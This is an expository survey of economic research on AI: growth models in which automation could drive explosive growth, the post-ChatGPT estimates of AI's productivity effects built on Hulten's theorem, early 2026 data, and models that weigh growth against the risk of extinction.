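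The Lab classes the rise in capital's share and the growing share of software and research in the capital stock as "strong evidence" of transformation. For each indicator, it holds the 2010 trend value flat and simulates how far the series might have wandered by chance. A series gets the strongest label if it is now above 95% of the simulated values. A series can therefore qualify by rising at its old pace, and the Lab describes both of its strong-evidence series as continuing their historical trends. It rates four of the other ten indicators as mild evidence and six as neutral.

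Nordhaus was surprised to find that computers' share of the capital stock fell after 2000, but that decline has since reversed. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. This spending could make Nordhaus's projection for information capital out of date well before capital's share of income departs from its trend. To reach 80% by 2040, that share would have to rise by about 2.3 percentage points a year, five times as fast as the trend he measured.

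## Growth models that allow an AI-driven explosion, 2017 to 2023

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in September 2017, hoping to set an agenda for a subject on which economists had written little. The papers appeared in 2019 as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, places the volume in a first generation of research that treated AI as a prediction technology or a general-purpose technology. If a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will repay, cheaper predictions make good data and human judgement more valuable. The gains arrive as banks reorganise around the technology, as factories did around electricity. A few papers in the volume, though, considered machines that could take over nearly all work, including research.

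### Automating one task at a time

Much of the later work on explosive growth builds on one of those papers, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). In their model, output depends on many tasks, and people do each task until firms automate it. Zeira's model worked the same way, but Aghion and colleagues assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so tasks that still need people become bottlenecks.

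Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, planning and building, with an elasticity of 0.5. Then

output = 2 ÷ (1/planning + 1/building)

One unit each of planning and building gives an output of 1. If machines make planning ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82, and a hundredfold improvement brings it to 1.98. Even infinitely productive planning only doubles output, because the economy still does one unit of building, though output can reach 4 if all the planners become builders. Planning's share of spending falls from half to 9% after the tenfold improvement and to 1% after the hundredfold one, which is the Baumol effect.

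The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.9 instead of 0.5, infinitely productive planning would multiply output by 512, even if no planner changed jobs.

The same arithmetic can explain why growth has not kept accelerating through two centuries of automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, workers concentrate on the other half and output can quadruple, provided there are enough machines. If firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, each halving takes 69 years, so output grows 2% a year, even as machines come close to doing everything. In one such simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers still end up with about two thirds of income. These results hold only if automation is the only kind of progress. If the machines themselves also improve, growth, capital's share of income or both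 will tend to rise.

### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues then applied the model to research, which also consists of many tasks. Charles Jones, one of the three, had shown in 1995 that growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Automation changes this, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which works like hiring more of them:

growth of knowledge = (growth in the number of researchers + effect of automation) ÷ (1 − φ)

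φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people discover more. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human research tasks every year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% every year. If φ is also 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, knowledge grows by 4% a year indefinitely.

Complete automation can bring a growth explosion. Aghion and colleagues call it "Type I" if output is finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's model, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite by a particular date. A Type II explosion can occur when machines do research. New ideas raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more machine researchers.

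If the elasticity between tasks is exactly one, a Type II explosion does not even require complete automation. Assuming that output rises in proportion to knowledge, it happens when

share of research tasks automated ÷ [(1 − φ) × share of production tasks people still do] > 1

If half of each kind of task is automated and φ is 0.5, the left side is 2, so growth explodes. But 0.5 is a generous value. Bloom and his co-authors estimated how fast ideas are getting harder to find across the US economy, and their estimate implies that φ is about −2.1, which lowers the left side to 0.32. With that φ, even if machines did all research, growth would explode only if they also did more than 68% of production, which includes factory, building and service work.

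The chapter's proof of this condition contains a wrong step, marked in Charles Jones's annotated copy, but the condition still holds. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced another.

With an elasticity below one, partial automation never leads to an explosion, because the tasks still done by people eventually limit growth. Aghion and colleagues also describe obstacles that would remain after full automation. Good ideas may be running out, in which case AI could provide better fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". The laws of physics also limit some essential activities. Thermodynamics leaves little room to make power stations more efficient, even though computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War. A superintelligent machine might therefore have only modest effects on output unless it also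 found far better ways of doing physical work. Lack of profit is another possible obstacle, because firms would have no reason to pay for the research steps that still needed people if AI made each invention obsolete almost at once.

Economists and AI researchers still use this framework. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones expects weak links to slow any acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies the task model to AI research and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations.

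### Who gains when machines replace labour

In a paper for the same conference, Anton Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz examined how AI would affect the distribution of income. They identified two ways it could increase inequality. Inventors and their companies collect part of the benefit as profit, and the new technology changes what everyone else can earn from their labour, land and capital.

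As long as AI raises output, the winners can in principle compensate the losers, even if machines come to do nearly all the work. Suppose output rises from 100 to 150 while total wages fall from 60 to 40, so that everyone else's income rises from 40 to 110. Taxing 20 of those gains and giving it to workers would restore their income and leave everyone else with 90, more than twice what they had before.

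Taxes usually discourage whatever they fall on, which could shrink the gains. Land is an exception, because its owners cannot respond to a tax by supplying less of it. If machine workers needed land and drove up its rent, a government could tax the rent without reducing output. Ruan points out that wages, rents, unemployment and inequality in such models depend on the elasticities and on policy. Compensating the workers who lose also requires their government to tax the winners, which would be hard if the winners lived in another country.

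### A funder asks about 30% growth

To decide how much to spend on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy asked how likely a growth explosion was, a question most growth theorists had not pursued. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year, and had estimated a roughly 80% chance that it would arrive by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect about 3% growth for the rest of the century, this estimate had to be wrong.

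Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found no such reasons in economics. He applied the usual 30% threshold to the whole world economy. His main argument starts from the long-run record, in which growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A common explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas, such as better farming methods, fed more people, who then came up with more ideas. In rich countries the loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth levelled off. Machine workers would restore the loop, because an economy could use extra output to make more of them.

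Davidson's colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Its median date for the first year of 30% growth was 2043. Davidson did not rely on this date, because the curve assumes that more output still leads to more people. It is also uncertain whether the loop caused the earlier acceleration. Most papers describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, and the ancient data are too poor to show which account is right.

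Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, based on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time and a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. In the companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he gave a central estimate of about 25%, though he called it unstable. He thought stagnation more likely, at around 40%, because the number of human researchers cannot keep growing as it has.

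These odds were far higher than those of other forecasters. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert was 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey had not prompted the experts to think about advanced AI or asked them about explosive growth.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked economists to review drafts of the report. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones, who had written the 2017 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely". He objected to reasoning from ratios. Growth may have risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, but if it started at zero the ratio is infinite, which would make any future rate look possible. History clearly shows an increase of about three percentage points.

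He also asked readers to imagine what 30% annual growth would involve. After 25 years people would be roughly 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is about 700), whereas Americans today are only about 100 times above the level at which people starve. Firms would have to replace their equipment repeatedly, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would resist. Some bottlenecks would also remain after full automation. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster. And if testing an AI's theories required a bigger particle collider, people or machines would first have to build one.

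Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument about ratios to dismiss 3% growth. He also suggested an easier route to enormous growth that requires no new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average, and bringing everyone up to that level within 18 years would mean growth of 30% a year. This would be harder than it sounds, because a millionaire's spending includes houses in the best locations, which no amount of labour can provide for everyone.

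Another reviewer, in *Comments from reviewer*, found explosive growth conceivable for a few decades but doubted that it would last. The reviewer assumed that one person could consume at most $4 billion a year, roughly how fast Bill Gates's wealth had been growing. Average output per person would reach that level in 46 years at 30% growth, or in about 600 years at 2%, and there might then be little point in producing more. The reviewer also asked why people would stay in charge of machines that were producing all the new ideas, a question that growth models leave out.

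Korinek also reviewed the report. According to Davidson, Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth* raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems could grow by 30% a year while the human economy it traded with did not.

Korinek and Trammell were meanwhile writing a survey of the models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, which circulated in draft from 2020. It groups models by what AI does in them, such as replacing labour, automating tasks or speeding up research. The models' results range from slightly faster growth to infinite output in finite time. The survey also cites an earlier forecast in which the most radical scenario, described as having "a transformative effect on growth", was only a doubling of rich countries' growth rates by 2035.

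### Three arguments for, nine against

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to weigh the whole debate, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They estimated that if AI can do nearly all human work, the chance of explosive growth this century is about 50%, and they considered any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's comparable figure was more than a third.

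Two of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth are the ideas loop and the surge in output as machines take over most tasks. The third depends on how cheaply firms could add machine workers, and requires no new ideas. They combined the price of AI chips in 2023 with an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and concluded that the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model passes 30% a year if the economy invests 20% of its output, a normal share for a rich country.

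The calculation is fragile because estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. At ten times the figure it used, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out robots. An industrial robot cost around $100,000, and if every machine worker needed one, the same formula implies that the economy would have to invest 83% of its output. Both kinds of hardware should get cheaper, but this could take decades.

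They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military rewards would be too great for restrictions to hold worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold | Unlikely |
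| Automation is slow | The last tasks automated add the most to output, so growth would still surge at the end | Unlikely |
| People cannot make AI reliable | It would have to keep people in about a quarter of tasks, with very poor substitution between tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have mostly been small or unbiased | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Adding machine workers raises output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
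| Customers prefer people | This probably covers only 5 to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let firms build more labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far from them | Very unlikely |

Nine obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth could together have about an even chance of preventing it. If each of the five "unlikely" ones had a 10% chance of doing so, each of the other four had a 3% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 52%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that they are not independent, since several depend on the same elasticity, and this makes it more likely that none of them applies.

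The reply on regulation takes its main historical example from Britain, which tried and failed between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself, so its failure is weak evidence about whether governments could agree to limit a technology that frightened them all. The reliability objection holds that unreliable AI would slow growth, but safety researchers regard the same unreliability as a danger. Companies might refuse to use AI systems they could not control, or they might use them anyway.

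### From theory to parameters

By 2023 it was hard to argue that explosive growth contradicted standard economics, because ordinary growth models produce it once machines can do people's work cheaply enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, still published a sceptical reply, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which called both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. Disagreement increasingly came down to a few numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how many times output could grow if some tasks always needed people, machines did the rest without limit, and workers moved to the tasks that were left:

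| Share of tasks that always need people | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 128 times | 8 times |

The larger figures are only theoretical, since land, energy and chips would run short long before output grew a millionfold. Even an eightfold increase would be explosive if it took eight years, because output would grow by about 30% a year. If it took 40 years, growth would be only about 5% a year.

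Economists don't know which row and column of the table apply. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States mostly lie between 0.45 and 0.87. But they come from decades when machines could not do whole jobs, and substitution between tasks may be easier or harder. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of tasks that will always need people, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. In June 2025 Potlogea and Ho, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw "no sign of convergence" between economists who expected small effects and researchers who thought explosive growth plausible.

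## Small macroeconomic estimates after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

While growth theorists debated what would happen if machines did nearly all work, other economists estimated how much existing AI systems would add to productivity over roughly ten years. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, experiments showed how much faster people worked with such tools, and most of the estimates scale up those results to the whole economy. They range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and two papers whose estimates differ tenfold use the same equation.

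### Hulten's theorem

The equation is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to AI, it is

gain in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of all production costs and software makes it 25% cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. In competitive markets, what firms pay for a task reflects what it adds to output, so economists can do this calculation without knowing how bookkeeping interacts with other work.

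Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the equation to test claims that AI would have very large economic effects. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, had circulated a draft in April 2024. He splits each of the equation's two terms in two:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years. The affected share of GDP is therefore 4.6%.
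- AI saves 27% of labour costs in those tasks, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost. The average cost saving is therefore 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The draft used a labour share of 57%, which gave 0.71%. That figure is easily misread as annual. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the draft, pointed out that it covered the whole decade, and called 0.71 points every year "a plausible estimate".

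GDP would rise by somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity makes new equipment more profitable and firms invest more. In the standard growth model, output per worker eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises output per worker by about 1.1%. Estimated gains in labour productivity are therefore larger than estimated gains in TFP, even for the same technology.

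### Where the inputs come from

The exposure figure comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, first released in 2023, which rated the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. They sorted the tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do well: none, up to half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all. For convenience, they also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

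Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, and he left out tasks with that score because he counted only those where AI could do more than half. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, goes back to the original definitions and counts these tasks as 70% exposed. This is the main reason Arnon's exposed share is 40%, twice Acemoglu's. Arnon's reading is closer to what Eloundou and colleagues meant. Putting 40% into Acemoglu's equation and changing nothing else doubles the gain to 1.3% over ten years.

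The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, at current costs, using it would save US firms money in only 23% of the relevant tasks. For example, a camera system that spots badly baked loaves might pay for itself in a large factory but not in a village bakery.

The 27% is the average result of two experiments, in which AI raised the productivity of customer service workers by 14% and of professionals doing writing tasks by 40%. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because it tested only one narrowly defined task.

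### The same equation with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's equation. The November 2026 version of the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two sets of inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
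| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

The tenfold gap comes from moderate differences in three inputs, which multiply together. Changing only the exposed share in Acemoglu's calculation raises the ten-year gain to 2.0%, changing only the profitable share raises it to 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving raises it to 1.0%.

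Of Aghion and Bunel's changes, the one to the exposed share has the largest effect and the weakest support. Two of the three studies they cite put exposure below 20%. They use the third, which gives 60% but rates the abilities a job needs instead of its individual tasks, and they assume that this share of tasks is also a share of GDP. Using Arnon's 40% instead lowers their estimate from 0.68 to 0.46 percentage points a year.

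Aghion and Bunel have better reasons for raising the other inputs. Acemoglu's estimate of 23% for the profitable share is based on the assumption that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they had recently, the share would reach about 50%. For the cost saving, Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment and use the 25% gain that customer service workers reached after three months with the tool, instead of the initial 14%.

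The calculator also includes a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors, hosted on the AI company Anthropic's website. Its "modest" scenario resembles Acemoglu's, with a TFP gain of 0.7% by 2030. In its "extreme" scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, is adopted in 60% of the places where people do them and more than doubles productivity there. TFP rises by 13.4% in six years, or about 2.1 points a year.

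### Estimates by other methods

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published one of the first widely quoted estimates in March 2023, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) also started from O\*NET, which grades the difficulty of work activities from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could handle 13 of 39 types of activity up to level 4, such as preparing the work schedule for a large shop, and concluded that it could automate a quarter of US work. They expected 7% of workers to lose their jobs to AI and most of them to find slightly less productive ones. Another 63% would keep their jobs and get more done.

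The result was an extra 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years. Most of this comes from workers who keep their jobs, since the estimate is still 1.2 points if nobody loses theirs. The bank based its estimate for these workers on five studies in which firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI typically saw productivity grow 2 to 3 points a year faster. These studies may overstate AI's effect, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology sooner and would probably have grown faster anyway.

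Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 points covers a ten-year period that begins only once about half of businesses use AI, so it was never a forecast for the 2020s. The bank initially left the effect out of its economic forecasts. In October 2023 it added 0.1 points to its forecast of US GDP growth for 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, as Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US global long term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023) reported. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives two reasons why these additions are so much smaller than 1.5 points. The bank's forecasts already included some technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would have counted part of it twice, and underlying productivity growth had been slowing.

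Aghion and Bunel also made a simpler estimate from history. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This method avoids guessing which tasks AI can do, but it assumes that AI will raise growth as much as the most successful technologies of the past century did.

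In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. They calculate the gains industry by industry and account for two effects between industries. Cheaper services from one industry reduce costs in others, which raises the total, and the Baumol effect lowers it.

In a later OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume that firms adopt AI as fast as they did electricity in the slow case, computers and the internet in the medium case, and mobile phones in the fast case. By 2034, between 30% and 60% of US firms would then use AI in their core business. Labour productivity growth would be 0.4 to 1.3 points higher in the United States and Britain, but 0.2 to 0.8 points higher in Italy and Japan, where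 finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief raised their 2024 study's upper figure for US TFP growth to 0.9 points.

Arnon adds a timetable to Acemoglu's equation, based on how earlier technologies such as the internet and cloud computing spread. In this projection, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable uses. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI.

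| Date | Source | Method | Measure (US) | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hatzius and colleagues | Difficulty of tasks, plus studies of early adopters | Labour productivity | 1.5 (scenarios from 0.3 to 2.9) |
| October 2023 | Goldman Sachs | As above, with gradual adoption | GDP | 0.1 in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 |
| April 2024, published 2025 | Acemoglu | Hulten's theorem | TFP | 0.07 |
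| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Hulten's theorem | TFP | 0.68 (range from 0.07 to 1.24) |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Comparison with electricity and computers | Labour productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| November 2024 | Filippucci and colleagues | Industry by industry | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| September 2025 | Arnon | Hulten's theorem with an adoption timetable | TFP | 0.01 in 2025, 0.2 in 2032 |
| October 2025 | Filippucci and colleagues | Industry by industry, three adoption speeds | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
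| May 2026 | Filippucci and colleagues | Industry by industry | TFP | Up to 0.9 |

The table covers only the best-known estimates. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, keeps a longer list.

### How far the equation can be trusted

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it uses each task's share of costs before the change. The resulting error in Acemoglu's estimate is small. If tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy become 14.4% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.67% when firms cannot substitute between tasks at all, and by 0.77% when the elasticity of substitution is 2. The gain is small in both cases, so critics of his estimate have to dispute the inputs or point to something the equation leaves out.

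The error is much bigger for large changes. In the two-task economy used earlier to illustrate bottlenecks, planning and building each take half of all costs and the elasticity is 0.5. If planning becomes ten times cheaper, the equation gives a cost saving of 45%. But once some planners have moved into building, the true saving is 57%.

The equation also limits how large the gains can be. Suppose AI could do every task, was always profitable to use and eliminated labour costs entirely. With labour at 60% of costs, the saving would be 60%, and the same resources would produce 2.5 times as much. Over ten years, that is growth of 9.6% a year, after which the gains stop. In models of explosive growth, the explosion comes from firms building ever more machine workers or from machines speeding up research. Acemoglu's calculation includes neither, so a small result from it is not evidence against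 explosive growth.

Critics have focused on Acemoglu's omission of AI's effects on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but dismisses the most important ones in a single sentence. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth. If TFP growth doubled from its 2025 rate of 0.8%, the extra growth would be more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

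Several economists share this concern. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, expected language models to raise the rate of innovation as well as workers' output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, classify generative AI as a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", though they expect firms to be slow to integrate it. Aghion and Bunel leave AI's effect on research out of their own estimates but think it could raise growth permanently. They also note that AI can propose millions of new materials much faster than laboratories can test them. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon partly justifies leaving research out, because a drug or material discovered in 2030 may not reach customers by 2034.

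The equation also leaves out new and better products. It measures savings on work that people already do, so a treatment for a previously incurable disease would not count. This omission could be serious. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report from a survey of US executives that firms' gains from AI come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

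### Acemoglu's caution and newer models

Acemoglu thought even 0.71% might be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because there is a clear measure of success and the right answer depends little on the situation. A customer service program can learn from thousands of conversations in which the agent solved the problem. Many other tasks involve "context-dependent factors affecting decision-making and no objective outcome measures". A manager who reorganises a department, for example, may never find out whether a different plan would have worked better. In his draft, Acemoglu assumed smaller savings on such tasks, which reduced the estimated ten-year gain to less than 0.55%.

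The distinction has held up fairly well. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. But several of the numbers in these estimates are based on systems that are now badly out of date.

The exposure ratings are one example. Even the OECD's "expanded capabilities" case assumes only better software built on top of the language models of 2023. Newer models can complete much longer software projects, according to research cited in a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues. Current models have also passed Goldman Sachs's limit of level 4. The bank's examples of level 6 include explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience, which current models do easily. In its scenario for AI that can work at level 6, labour productivity grows by an extra 2.9 percentage points a year instead of 1.5.

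Acemoglu's estimate of the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate also looks too low. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which would cut the computing cost of a given task by two thirds annually. In the computer vision study's fastest scenario, costs halve each year and about 80% of exposed tasks become profitable within ten years. Firms also have to pay for engineers, data and legal advice, which are not getting cheaper nearly as fast, so 80% is probably near the top of the plausible range. Using 80% with Arnon's 40% exposure, and keeping Acemoglu's other two inputs, raises his ten-year gain sevenfold to 4.6%.

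The estimate of cost savings is harder to update. The experiments mostly measured people working with an AI assistant, and a system that completes a whole task alone could save far more than 27%. But someone still has to check the result, and a firm saves money only if it gives workers other work in the freed time or cuts its payroll.

### What the 2026 data show

Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and published it in November. They find little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and report that AI use is growing quickly but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Effects on employment are small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Arnon had found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but such jobs make up only about 1% of the total. The Federal Reserve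 economists still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

The clearest effects so far come from building AI systems. Spending on data centres has risen sharply, pushing up the prices of memory chips and other components enough to raise overall inflation. This spending raises US GDP only to the extent that it pays for American goods and services. If a $100 million data centre uses $70 million of imported equipment, it adds only $30 million to GDP.

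Extra GDP from construction could disappear if firms stopped building, whereas Acemoglu estimates a lasting increase in how much the economy can produce from the same resources.

AI can greatly raise productivity in particular tasks while barely raising it in the economy as a whole. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*). By Hulten's theorem, a 30% saving on work that makes up 1% of costs raises TFP by only 0.3%.

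FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. The timing fits AI but does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Even if it did, a sector that produces 5% of output and raises its productivity growth by five percentage points adds only a quarter of a point to overall growth.

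Official statistics are poorly suited to finding the cause. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

Companies' own reports may not be a reliable signal either. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, expects companies to announce eagerly when AI is paying off. But the executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues already report larger gains than their firms' figures show. The executives might be too optimistic, or the figures might lag, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

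The 2026 data cannot show which estimate is best, because even the larger ones allow for small effects at first. Goldman Sachs expected no measurable effect on US GDP before 2027, and Arnon's projected contribution for 2025 is far too small to detect. The estimates differ more clearly in the early 2030s. If everything else stayed as it was in 2025, TFP would grow about 1.5% a year under Aghion and Bunel's central estimate and less than 0.9% under Acemoglu's.

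## Existential risk in economic models, 2020 to 2026

The productivity estimates that followed ChatGPT leave out the chance that AI does enormous harm. In a smaller group of papers, economists study how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth, and how much it should spend to reduce that risk. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the acceptable risk can be as high as one in three or as low as one in fifty.

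### Growing through the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued that economic growth can make the world more dangerous at first and safer later. New technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI create new ways to destroy civilisation. But growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. He later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell. In the simplest version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use,

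yearly risk of catastrophe = constant × technology^α × (share of potential output consumed)^β

In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming everything they can, the risk doubles. If they instead hold consumption constant and spend all the extra output on safety, the share they consume halves. This divides the doubled risk by four, leaving it at half its original level. Growth can make the world safer only if β is larger than α, so that safety spending can reduce risk by more than new technology adds.

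Whether people choose to spend enough depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much if γ is 2. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilisation has a chance of avoiding catastrophe for good only if γ is above 1. With γ at 1.5, the best policy eventually halves the yearly risk each time consumption quadruples, which is fast enough to keep the total risk over all future years finite. At exactly 1, the risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is certain eventually. Below 1, the risk never falls to zero.

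Their simulation assumes a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current risk of 0.1% a year, a figure they take from a 2007 review of climate policy. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. Freezing technology at today's level would keep the risk at 0.1% a year for ever, leaving civilisation a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

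Growth may not be enough, however. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner also described a world in which consumption raises the risk much more strongly than safety spending lowers it, and new ideas quickly get harder to find. The risk then keeps rising even if nearly everyone works on safety. He had little data on whether the real world is like this, but thought it "surprisingly possible".

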